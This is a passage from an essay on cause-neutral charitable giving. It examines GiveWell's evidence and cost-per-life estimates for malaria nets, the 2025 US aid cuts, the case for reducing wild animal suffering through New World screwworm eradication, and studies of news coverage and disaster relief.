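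Most of the trials lasted between six months and two years, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021), and nearly all of those that measured child deaths took place in parts of Africa with intense transmission. Mosquitoes have also evolved since then, and WHO has confirmed resistance to at least one insecticide in 49 countries. Cochrane's *Insecticide treated nets preventing malaria* considered resistance but called its importance unclear and did not downgrade the evidence.

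Manufacturers have responded with nets that carry a second active ingredient. In a Tanzanian trial (Mosha et al., 2022), nets with the insecticide chlorfenapyr more than halved malaria in children in the first year and cut it by over a third in the second, compared with ordinary treated nets. The trial compared cases, so concluding that the new nets also save more lives requires assuming that deaths fall when cases do, which seems safe. Nets with two active ingredients made up 74 per cent of those distributed in 2025, up from 20 per cent two years earlier, according to Pluboard's *African leaders seek "new era" of malaria funding after U.S. aid cut* (2026).

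Nets may not work as well in ordinary campaigns as they did in trials. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) used household surveys from many countries and found lower child mortality where net ownership had grown. But those places may also have improved in other ways that lowered mortality. GiveWell recently tried a better comparison in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where provinces hold their campaigns at different times, by comparing children born just after a campaign with children born just before one.

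GiveWell's blog post on this work reports that campaigns reduced child deaths. The details in GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* are less decisive. Mortality was 16 per cent lower among children born in the year after a campaign, but the confidence interval includes a small increase. The evidence is stronger for all the post-campaign birth groups combined (p = 0.021). GiveWell's model predicted a fall of at most about 14 per cent, so the survey supports the model but adds little precision.

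### Preventive medicine and vaccines

Where malaria is seasonal, health workers can give every young child a full course of antimalarial drugs at intervals through the rainy months, whether or not the child is ill. *Essential interventions for child health* summarises trials in which this cut clinical malaria by 74 per cent and severe malaria by 73 per cent. The protection ended when the drugs stopped, so health workers must repeat the courses every year. GiveWell estimated that a $57 million grant for seasonal medicine in 2024 would treat 7.2 million children at $7.92 each and save about 18,200 lives, at $3,132 per life.

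The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, reduced deaths from all causes by 13 per cent among children of eligible age in pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi (Cullinan, 2026, *Malaria Progress Stalls As Mosquitoes Evolve And Funding Falls*). Twenty-five countries now use a malaria vaccine, but most use it on a smaller scale than they planned, mainly because they lack money.

### From a million dollars to a life saved

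GiveWell's clearest worked example comes from a $96 million grant it recommended in December 2024 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets for national campaigns. GiveWell's *Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria, and Zambia* includes these figures for Nigeria. The child-years and expected deaths come from multiplying these figures.

| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Result for $1 million |
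|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 extra children |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,200 child-years |
| Yearly risk of death from malaria | 0.68% | 314 expected deaths |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |

That is about $5,875 for each child's death averted. A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but reaching one young child costs four times as much because most nets go to older people in the household. GiveWell's final figure is about $4,300 per life saved, after adjustments that include counting the lives saved among those older people.

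The trials supply only one of the five inputs, and another, the yearly risk of death, is less certain. Across GiveWell's plausible range for the effect of nets on malaria deaths, the grant's value varies by a factor of about 1.5. Across its range for the yearly risk of death, 0.34 to 1.02 per cent, the value varies by a factor of three. Few African countries record causes of death well, so researchers estimate them with models, which give different results. GiveWell's estimate of malaria deaths in Chad rose by 72 per cent when it added other sources to the one it had mostly relied on.

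To compare nets with other programmes, GiveWell also has to make a moral judgement. It values averting a young child's death at 116, on a scale where doubling one person's income for a year is 1. On that basis, the child deaths averted are enough to make the Nigerian campaigns 6 times as good as its benchmark, giving the money to poor households as cash. Those deaths account for half the modelled benefits, deaths averted among older people for 20 per cent and higher incomes in adulthood for 30 per cent, so the total is about 12 times the benchmark. Further adjustments raise it to 15.

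A donor who assigned half that value to averting a death would still put the campaigns at about 10 times the benchmark, above the 8 times that GiveWell then required. So people with fairly different values can agree on nets. They would have more trouble agreeing on how nets compare with a programme that raises incomes and saves no lives.

#### Other funders' responses

Near the end of its calculation, GiveWell deducts 15 per cent to account for other funders. If it pays for nets that another donor would have bought, its money in effect pays for whatever that donor does instead. The main other donors are the Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell put the chance that another donor would have bought the nets at 20 per cent in Nigeria. The deduction is smaller than that because the displaced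 money still does some good. GiveWell thinks the Global Fund's average programme is about 5 times as good as GiveWell's own benchmark.

Displacement matters more in GiveWell's latest and largest grant. *ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths. GiveWell counts only 46 million of the nets as extra, because without the grant the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets for part of the country. With the grant, the Global Fund can spend that money on delivering the nets GiveWell has paid for. The grant costs $6 per extra net and about $4,100 per death averted.

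GiveWell's reasons for choosing the DRC illustrate neutral method well. It estimates that malaria contributes to about 56 per cent of deaths among children under five there. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10 per cent of its malaria money, so the DRC, with about 11 per cent of the world's malaria deaths, runs short of funding. GiveWell estimated that 16 of the 26 provinces would otherwise have had no mass net campaign. Nets there last only about 18 months, but campaigns come 30 to 40 months apart, so the grant pays for a second round in up to five provinces.

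### What the totals count

Published totals for GiveWell's work differ because they cover different grants and years. Its older estimate of 340,000 lives saved covers about $1.45 billion that it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, or roughly $4,300 per life. GiveWell now estimates, in impact figures updated in October 2026, that all the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will avert over 430,000 deaths. The same page lists more than $3.5 billion in money directed, but that total runs to September 2026, so dividing it by the number of deaths averted would overstate the cost per life.

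These are forecasts from models like the Nigerian one, and nobody can count the children who would otherwise have died. They also include programmes other than malaria. Malaria received 39 per cent of the $427 million GiveWell directed that year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. GiveWell (2026) reports that it has directed more than $600 million to net campaigns and more than $500 million to seasonal medicine over its history.

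Rich countries are willing to pay far more to save a life. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $13.7 million when deciding whether safety measures were worth their cost. Many road improvements save lives for much less than this ceiling, which is about 3,000 times GiveWell's figure for Nigeria. Britain's health service has long paid £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, $4,300 per life saved works out to about $70 per year of life.

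### Why lives have become dearer

An early GiveWell estimate, quoted in a comment on GiveWell's blog, was $1,700 per young child's life saved. By 2020, GiveWell's worked example for Guinea was $4,500. Some of this rise probably comes from changes in method, but some is real, because populations are growing and newer nets that kill resistant mosquitoes cost more.

The estimates have changed little since 2020, at $4,500, $4,300 and $4,100, though they refer to different countries. GiveWell has, however, lowered its funding bar. In 2025 it generally considered programmes at least 8 times as good as its benchmark, and by May 2026 the bar was 6 times. If the DRC grant is 16 times as good as the benchmark and costs $4,100 per death averted, a grant with the same mix of benefits would cost about $8,200 per death averted at the old bar and $11,000 at the new one.

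GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar fell as its funding grew, as expected with diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving, which provided $212 million of the DRC grant, raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It expects the increase to bring GiveWell's least cost-effective grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own bar.

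The $11,000 figure is more relevant than the $4,100 one to a donor deciding today. GiveWell would presumably have funded the nets in the DRC without her, so her money pays for something nearer GiveWell's funding bar. Even at $11,000, saving a life costs less than a thousandth of the American figure.

### The 2025 aid cuts

Governments pay for most malaria work, although the cause seems non-ideological and a donor can support nets without holding any view on capitalism. National malaria programmes organise the campaigns, and taxpayers finance most of the Global Fund. According to CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, the United States had been providing roughly a third of the world's malaria funding.

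In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid payments and began to dissolve USAID, the agency that handled almost all its direct malaria assistance. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that the government had terminated 80 per cent of 157 global health awards that included malaria work, according to *How the U.S. aid freeze threatens the global fight against malaria* (2025). CEPS reported that the freezes derailed 40 per cent of planned net distributions and 30 per cent of seasonal medicine campaigns, and estimated that the President's Malaria Initiative could have prevented 107,000 deaths in 2025.

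The eventual cuts were smaller than these figures suggested. The government reinstated many malaria contracts, and GiveWell said the early effects were less severe than the 90 per cent cut it had first feared. The administration proposed cutting malaria funding by 47 per cent for fiscal year 2026, but funding for the President's Malaria Initiative stayed level at $795 million, according to CIDRAP's *'We are worried': Malaria mounts a comeback after slashed US funding*. Worldwide malaria funding fell by 10.8 per cent in 2025, from $3.98 billion to $3.55 billion.

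WHO's estimates do not show a surge in deaths so far. Cases rose by about 9 million in 2025 and deaths by about 6,000. WHO's first estimates for 2024, before the cuts, also showed cases rising by about 9 million, and deaths by 12,000. War, floods and drug resistance also push the numbers up, so it would be wrong to attribute even the 6,000 extra deaths to the cuts.

The 2025 figures still don't show that the cuts were harmless. A net that a family received in 2024 gave some protection in 2025, so much of the damage from a cancelled campaign comes later, and the 2026 figures will be a much better test. The cuts also weakened the data, as WHO's previous report linked the cuts to the cancellation or postponement of most planned surveys, according to ContagionLive (2025). Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, correctly predicted in his *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*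 that cases and deaths would rise in 2025, and expected 2026 to be worse unless governments acted.

#### Private money and public budgets

GiveWell approved 25 grants worth about $53 million in direct response to the cuts, two-thirds of it for malaria. Some of the money bought diagnostic tests for Nigeria, and some went to guaranteeing payments so that campaigns could go ahead on time. The malaria share was about $36 million, equal to a twelfth of the $430 million drop in worldwide malaria funding.

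Political decisions can affect more malaria funding than GiveWell directs. The President's Malaria Initiative received about $370 million more for a single year than it would have under the proposed cut, and that difference is more than twice what GiveWell directed to malaria in 2025. But a neutral donor has to consider what her own money can change. If the American programme is as cost-effective as the Global Fund's average, 5 times the benchmark, then $370 million spent there does as much good as about $116 million spent on nets in the DRC at 16 times the benchmark. Spending $1 million on lobbying would then do more good than spending it on those nets if it raised the chance of saving the budget by more than about 0.9 percentage points. To do more good than a grant at GiveWell's current bar, it would need to raise that chance by about a third of a percentage point.

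Those thresholds are low enough that lobbying is worth considering. But it is hard to check whether lobbying meets them, because many groups lobby on the same budget and legislators might have protected it anyway. Even when Congress approves a budget, it helps nobody until the administration spends the money.

The cuts can also make private money more valuable. If a government withdraws from a province and no one else steps in, the next donor pays for nets that children would otherwise have gone without. This can be true even while politics has the larger total effect. It applies only where other funders leave a gap, which is why GiveWell works hard to predict what they will do.

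### Beyond the reach of trials

GiveWell attributes 30 per cent of the benefits of the Nigerian campaigns to higher adult incomes, based on two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns in the Americas and India. From these it estimates that preventing one case of childhood malaria raises adult income by 0.6 per cent for 40 years. The studies were not randomised. They compared people whom eradication had affected to different degrees, and GiveWell discounted their results to allow for this. No net trial lasted nearly long enough to check the effect on adult income. Without any income benefits, the Nigerian campaigns would still be about 10 times as good as the benchmark.

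The effect on governments and other donors is harder to bound. GiveWell will provide about two-thirds of the money for the DRC's next round of net campaigns, up from 36 per cent in the previous one. It acknowledges that becoming the dominant funder could lead others to reduce their commitments, in this round or later ones. It has also speculated that its earlier grants slightly reduced American malaria funding in Nigeria. A trial that gives nets to some villages and not others cannot detect such responses, because both groups depend on the same health ministry and donors.

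## Wild animals: estimates without trials

Wild animal suffering is a harder test of cause neutrality than malaria. Governments already spend billions on malaria, and nobody thinks less of a donor who gives to it. Hardly anyone campaigns for wild animals as individuals. Conservation groups protect species and habitats, but a species can thrive while most of its members starve. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, lists wild animal suffering as a neglected concern that effective altruists have begun to notice. Even Wild Animal Initiative, the field's main research organisation, doesn't campaign. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, agreed on the EA Forum that the movement needed a small campaigning group, but thought it should be a separate organisation.

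Wild animal suffering may be an enormous problem, but the evidence about it is thin. Nobody has run the equivalent of a bed net trial, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a population of deer or herring feels better than it did last year. A cause-neutral donor therefore has to work from estimates that can plausibly differ a hundredfold.

### How many wild animals there are

Vinding argues in *Distrusting salience* that Singer's point that steady suffering seldom makes the news applies to animals too. He gives rough counts of the animals alive at any time and the average number of neurons in each. Three surveys supply other figures: *The biomass distribution on Earth* by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) for insects and their relatives, Callaghan and colleagues' *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (2021), and van den Hoogen and colleagues' *Soil nematode abundance*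 (2019).

| Group | Alive at one time | Neurons per animal | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 86 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Wild birds | 50 billion to 400 billion | varies widely | not estimated |
| Fish | about 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 10²¹ |
| Land arthropods (insects, mites, spiders) | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 15,000 | 10²² to 10²³ |
| Nematodes (tiny worms) | 4 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 300 | 1 to 3 × 10²³ |

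The fish estimate is the least certain of the vertebrate counts. Most fish belong to small species that live in deep water, and estimates of their combined weight differ about tenfold. Even so, the counts are the best-known part of the problem.

Wild fish have slightly more neurons in total than all living people. A donor therefore can't dismiss wild animals because their brains are small without also considering how many there are. She might still think that a trillion tiny brains matter little in total, and Vinding does not claim that neurons measure moral importance.

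### The argument from offspring

A large number of animals is a large problem only if many of them fare badly. The usual argument that they do starts from how animals reproduce. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young, about 9,998 die before breeding, mostly soon after hatching, from starvation or predators. Biologists call species that reproduce this way r-selected. If a typical life in such a species lasts a few days and ends painfully, most lives in nature seem likely to contain more suffering than enjoyment.

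The argument has gaps even before any mathematics is done. Many of the young die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything. A three-minute life also holds little suffering, however it ends, and there is no obvious way to weigh thousands of such lives against the six-year life of one adult fish.

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist then at Monash University in Australia, tried to give the argument a firmer basis. He proposed a new science of animals' welfare, which he defined as enjoyment minus suffering over time. Researchers would study which species have welfare, whether that welfare is positive, and how people could raise it. To answer the second question, he treated enjoyment as an evolved reward for breeding and suffering as an evolved punishment for failing to breed, both of which use up bodily resources.

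Let n be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds, E the enjoyment of each successful animal, and S the suffering of each failing one. Suffering takes more resources than enjoyment as an incentive, because n animals suffer for each one that enjoys success. Natural selection therefore limits suffering to the point where its marginal return is n times that of enjoyment, or S′ = nE′. Each failing animal suffers less than each successful one enjoys, and the gap widens as n rises. But total suffering is nS, which Ng concluded must exceed E so long as both kinds of feeling have diminishing returns. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

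Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, reported that the proof was wrong. Diminishing returns are not enough. The returns have to diminish so fast that even the square of the curve flattens out. A simple family of curves shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that the feeling produced equals the resources spent, raised to some power below 1. All such curves have diminishing returns, so all of them met Ng's original condition. Solving the model for three powers gives these ratios of total suffering to total enjoyment:

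| Power | 10 failures per success | 100 failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 4.6 | 22 |
| ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ¾ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Nobody knows which row is nearest the truth. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception, where people can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm one but not a 100 cm line from a 101 cm one. With this curve, the answer depends on the total resources an animal has available for feeling. Larger amounts shift the balance towards suffering, which suggests that animals with more intense experiences may have worse lives. Groff and Ng concluded that evolutionary theory alone cannot settle whether suffering or enjoyment is greater, and asked others to revise the many pessimistic writings that had relied on the 1995 result. Groff observed in a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), that when authors seemed to have several sources for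 the pessimistic claim, those sources often all cited Ng.

The correction removed one argument that suffering predominates, but it did not show that enjoyment does. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, disputes a related idea, that evolution would make unavoidable suffering milder because such suffering teaches the animal nothing. One reason to doubt this is that a starving hatchling can't know it is doomed, so the hunger that drives its one lucky sibling to feed presumably hurts it just as much. Gloor quotes Groff agreeing that evolutionary reasoning of this kind deserves little weight, and adds that we would learn more from studying individual animals closely than from abstract arguments.

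A donor doesn't always need to know whether wild animals' lives are good overall. If she can remove a parasite without changing how many animals are born, she only has to believe that the animals are better off without it. That question does matter when a project changes the size of a population. Groff and Ng report that some writers think animal suffering justifies destroying habitats, which would be a catastrophe for the animals if their lives are mostly good. Groff and Ng recommend research into welfare and, in the meantime, ordinary conservation.

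### Sentience and welfare ranges

To compare a deer with a child, the donor needs two more numbers. One is the probability that the deer is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything good or bad. The other is its welfare range, an estimate of how intense its best and worst experiences can be compared with a human's.

The Moral Weight Project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, is the most thorough attempt to estimate both whether animals are sentient and how intensely they can feel. Its researchers listed about 90 traits that might bear on an animal's capacity to feel, such as whether it gives up food to avoid pain, and searched the literature for evidence of each in 11 farmed species. They then averaged the results of several models of how the traits relate to intensity. On a scale where humans score 1, the 2023 medians, which already allow for doubt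 about sentience, were 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens, 0.06 for salmon, 0.03 for shrimp, 0.01 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms.

The medians look more precise than they are. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.87 for chickens and from 0 to more than 1 for shrimp, so the project could not rule out that shrimp feel nothing, or that they feel more intensely than people. The researchers also assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that the worst pain is as bad as the best pleasure is good. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that research on animals has concentrated on pain, so there is less evidence about how good an animal's life can get.

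Neuron counts would give very different answers. A chicken has about 200 million neurons, or 0.2 per cent of a human's, whereas the project's median estimate is 33 per cent. For an average insect, the two approaches differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Biological evidence does not settle which approach is right, because the dispute is partly about what produces feeling.

### Contraception, vaccines and predators

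Wildlife managers already do some of what a donor might fund, though for other reasons. On Assateague Island, off the American east coast, they have darted wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine since the 1990s, mainly to protect the island's plants. Treated mares have lived much longer than untreated ones, probably because pregnancy and nursing wear a mare down. If the argument from offspring is right, contraception should help most in species whose young nearly all die, but nobody can dart those animals one at a time.

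European governments rid much of the continent of fox rabies by scattering baits that contain vaccine. They did it to protect people and livestock, but it also spared foxes a dreadful death. Fox numbers then rose, which was presumably bad for hares, and no one has worked out the net effect on the animals' welfare.

More radical proposals concern predators. According to Groff and Ng, the economist Tyler Cowen favours modest steps such as not reintroducing carnivores, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that people should hope that predatory species gradually die out. No organisation is seriously trying to bring that about. Much of the field's work is research, and the field has lost some supporters. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare*, written by a former enthusiast, concludes that helping wild animals looks less cost-effective over the next ten years than helping farmed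 ones.

### The New World screwworm

One proposal, on the New World screwworm, has moved far beyond research because it also concerns cattle. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, even wounds as small as a tick bite. The larvae eat living flesh for five to seven days, and the growing wound attracts more flies. Untreated animals often die.

The United States eliminated the fly in 1966 with the sterile insect technique. Workers breed flies in huge numbers, sterilise them with radiation and release them. Females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The US and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and held it at the Panamanian border with continual releases costing more than $15 million a year. For decades this spared an unknown number of wild animals a horrible death,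 although nobody did it for that reason.

The barrier failed in 2023. Gene Drive Network's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future* attributes this to several causes, including pandemic disruption at the only factory making sterile flies and more people and animals crossing the jungle between Colombia and Panama. Smuggling also contributed, and *Illegal cattle trade brings New World Screwworm to wildlife*, by Keatts, Guerra and colleagues, traces known trafficking routes from Nicaragua to Mexico, which the fly reached in late 2024. In August 2025, doctors in Maryland diagnosed the first human case in the US for almost a decade, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm*.

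On 3 June 2026 officials confirmed the first animal infested with New World screwworm in the current U.S. outbreak (Gibbs 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). Within days the governor of Texas had expanded a disaster declaration (Simpson and Garcia 2026, *Second screwworm case in Texas confirmed, as Abbott expands state disaster declaration*). By mid-November there were 139 cases across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them that month (The Gilmer Mirror 2026, *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states*). The numbers are far larger further south, where officials in Mexico and Central America had counted over 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people by October (Gibbs 2026).

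Screwworm became a political issue because of cattle. Beef prices were already near record highs, and the US had barred Mexican cattle until a phased reopening began in August. The Department of Agriculture announced about $105 million for better ways to detect and control the fly. Birenbaum (2026), in *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*, found that both parties agreed the country was producing far too few sterile flies.

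By July 2025, governments from Panama to Mexico had recorded almost 100,000 infested domestic animals but only a few dozen wild ones, including sloths, howler monkeys and tapirs. The ratio mostly reflects where vets look. The one outbreak researchers could follow closely killed 20 per cent of Florida's endangered Key deer in 2017. Keatts and colleagues estimate that catching and treating a single tapir costs $3,000 to $5,000, about what GiveWell pays to save a child from malaria. Removing the fly may be the only cheap way to help wild animals here.

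#### South America

The screwworm fly has always lived in South America, and no government has tried to eradicate it across the continent. Screwworm Free Future's *Launching Screwworm-Free Future* announced a volunteer group to lobby for eradication there. The group, which asked for as little as $15,000 to start, later became an organisation with a full-time director. Its pitch to governments is about farming, since ranchers in Brazil alone lose something like half a billion dollars a year and the group expected little interest in wild animals outside effective altruism.

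The American emergency has helped this plan by bringing attention, money and new fly factories, but it has also hurt it. Uruguay had a $114 million eradication programme ready but had to postpone it because the sterile flies went to the Panama barrier instead, Moreno and a co-author reported on the EA Forum. So political salience drew resources towards cattle in the north and away from the continent where most of the wild animals the fly infests live.

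The same two writers, one of them a former member of the group, doubt that anyone can eradicate the fly across South America soon. Winters killed off many flies in the United States, but Brazil's rainforest shelters them all year. Only about 1 sterile male in 50 mates. The writers see a more than 90 per cent chance that full eradication won't happen in the next few decades without American support, cooperation from nearly every country, and a gene drive. A gene drive is a genetic change that almost all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of half, so it spreads through a population by itself. Researchers in Uruguay are working on one for screwworm but have no usable product.

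### An illustrative estimate

The figures in this example are invented, except where a source is given. Suppose $10 million of lobbying and gene drive research raises by one percentage point the chance that South America eradicates the fly ten years sooner than it otherwise would. Suppose the fly infests 100 million wild mammals there a year. Ten years of eradication spares a billion animals, and a 1 per cent chance of that is worth 10 million, or one animal per dollar. (Screwworm Free Future's own estimate was about 100 animals per dollar, with what it called extreme uncertainty.)

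Suppose that being eaten alive for a week is as bad, for a person, as losing a tenth of a healthy year, that the animal has a 90 per cent chance of being sentient, and that its welfare range is 0.3 if it is. Each dollar then does as much good as adding 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 healthy years. That is $37 per healthy year, compared with about $70 for bed nets in Nigeria, so fighting the screwworm would do about twice as much good per dollar.

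The next table changes one input at a time. Its welfare ranges are the ends of the Moral Weight Project's interval for chickens.

| Input | First guess | Low value | Cost per healthy year | High value | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sentience | 0.9 | 0.5 | $67 | 1 | $33 |
| Welfare range | 0.3 | 0.002 | $5,600 | 0.87 | $13 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.01% | $3,700 | 5% | $7 |
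| Animals infested a year | 100 million | 1 million | $3,700 | 500 million | $7 |

Sentience, which people tend to argue about, hardly affects the comparison for mammals. Even with a 50 per cent probability that mammals are sentient, the screwworm project roughly ties with nets. Sentience would matter a great deal for insects, since a sceptic might reasonably put the probability at 1 per cent. Each of the other three inputs alone can reverse the ranking. Nets rank higher if the chance of success is below about half a per cent, or if the fly infests fewer than about 53 million wild mammals a year.

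That last number is very uncertain. A commenter on the group's launch post, passing on a biologist's doubts, pointed out that the estimate relied on infestation rates in feral pigs. Small rodents and bats, which make up most wild mammals, may rarely get screwworm. The only other evidence anyone offered was a 1937 study that found screwworm in 12 of 298 wild rabbits in North America. The commenter thought the true total could be closer to a million animals than a billion.

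The choice can depend on how a donor handles that doubt. If she gives even odds to 1 million and 500 million, the expected number is about 250 million, and the project costs $15 per healthy year. On expected value, the screwworm project is much better than nets. But a risk-averse donor could still choose nets, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the real cost is $3,700 per healthy year.

The example also ignores that a deer saved from screwworm will later die of something else. If that death is half as bad, the advantage over nets disappears. The flies also count, if they can feel. A single fly lays 200 to 400 eggs in a wound. If each larva has the project's welfare range for silkworms, 300 larvae have a combined range of 0.6, about twice that of the animal they are eating. Their brief lives seem unlikely to contain anything as intense as the host's pain, but a donor who counts everyone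 impartially can't exclude them for being disgusting.

### Objections to intervening in nature

The most common objection is the risk of side effects. In *Wild Animal Suffering Is Intractable* (2018), the philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves grant that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to predict whether a large intervention would reduce suffering or increase it. They examine two gene-editing proposals and ask for models of the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and welfare before anyone goes ahead.

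Eradicating the screwworm, for example, could make herds healthier, which could lead to more ranching and more cleared rainforest. The same commenter thought fires might then kill more animals than the fly does now. The fly's removal from North America is about as good a natural experiment as the field will get. Moreno and his co-author found no evidence of ecological damage there, but they found no studies from the tropical part of the fly's range.

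Defenders of intervention have two replies. The first is to proceed carefully: *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues for a precautionary approach, and Kyle Johannsen argues in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020) that the present duty is to research safe methods, not to use risky ones. The second is that everything has unpredictable effects on wild animals, including bed nets, since the children they save will grow up to eat, farm and build. Someone who ignores those effects when judging nets should not treat them as a decisive objection to helping deer. This is a fair point, but the cases still differ. The main benefit of nets is well measured, and the unknown effects fall on other creatures. With wild animals, the benefit and the possible harm fall on the same kinds of creature and may be of similar size, so it is uncertain whether an intervention does more good than harm. Chappell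 defends acting on rough estimates, but he also says that someone truly clueless about an action's consequences has little reason to do it.

#### Wild nature and animal sovereignty

Other critics would object even if the intervention worked. Some environmentalists value natural processes for their own sake, or value species above individuals. Many people see deliberately wiping out a native insect as different from clearing an invasive one. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue on the animals' behalf. They regard wild animals as members of sovereign communities, rather like foreign nations, who are competent to run their own lives. In their view, humans may help after a disaster, but managing predation and food supply would amount to colonial rule.

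Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, answers that nations earn sovereignty by keeping their members reasonably safe. If nearly all of a country's children starved, it would look like a failed state, and outsiders would have strong reasons to step in. His reply relies only on the undisputed part of the argument from offspring, that most young animals die. In *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022), Catia Faria appeals to consistency. People would not leave humans to die of parasites out of respect for nature, and she finds no good reason to treat other animals differently when help is feasible and does more good than harm overall. Johannsen hopes that gene editing might eventually help animals without constant interference in their lives.

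A donor persuaded by Donaldson and Kymlicka can treat wild animals' sovereignty as a side-constraint and remain cause neutral. That constraint would rule out managing whole ecosystems, but it is much less clear that it would rule out removing a parasite that cattle ranching has spread. Keatts and colleagues note that today's large herds expose wildlife to more screwworm than it faced before eradication, which makes the problem partly human-made.

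#### Tiny probabilities and vast numbers

The last objection is that a donor who follows expected value without limit seems bound to give her money to nematodes on the basis of two made-up numbers. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that nematodes feel anything, and that, if they do, each one's welfare range is a millionth of a human's. With 10²¹ nematodes, their expected total welfare range still equals that of a billion people.

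She could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but small probabilities are hard to avoid in public life. In the threshold model of a political campaign, when only half the necessary people had joined, one more supporter had a 1 in 1,500,000 chance of deciding the result, and few would call it foolish to count that chance. Chappell similarly argues that effective altruists can't refuse to guess at other unquantified benefits, since they are willing to guess at the value of preventing human extinction.

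It seems better to distinguish probabilities by where they come from. The campaigner's figure follows from assumptions that people can check against actual votes, and better evidence would change it. The one-in-a-million figure for nematodes could as easily be one in a billion, and no experiment now available could distinguish the two. The screwworm estimate is much more like the campaigner's, because deer are almost certainly sentient and field biologists could narrow down the most important number by examining more than 298 rabbits.

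## Experiments and surveys on how people choose causes

Cause neutrality is worth the trouble only if the news and personal attachments often fail to lead donors to the problems where help does the most good. Economists have tested the influence of news using natural disasters, where death counts give a rough measure of need. Psychologists have tested the influence of attachment by asking people to choose between charities.

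### News and disaster relief

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days later, which released American aid. The victims of the 1999 storm got no US government aid.

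Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage affects relief, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Severe disasters tend to attract both coverage and aid, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect on aid. The economists therefore looked for events that change coverage without changing need, such as the Olympics, which fill the news on dates unrelated to when disasters happen. They also measured how much time networks gave to their top three stories each evening, which averaged 16.5 minutes on the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal. They used this competing news to predict which disasters were less likely to be covered, then checked whether those disasters were also less likely to receive relief.

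Overall, about one disaster in ten made the news and one in five received relief. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Games needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. For borderline disasters, which the networks cover only when little else is happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because officials respond to the worst disasters and ignore the smallest regardless of news coverage.

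Big news might also distract officials directly, which would produce the same pattern without any influence from television. Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the heaviest news and got a similar but less certain estimate. This makes distraction a less likely explanation, since officials are unlikely to become more generous just because there is little news.

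They also estimated how many people different disasters must kill to have the same chance of coverage, holding constant the number of people affected, the country and the date.

| Type of disaster | Share that made the network news | Deaths needed to match one death in a volcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
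| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

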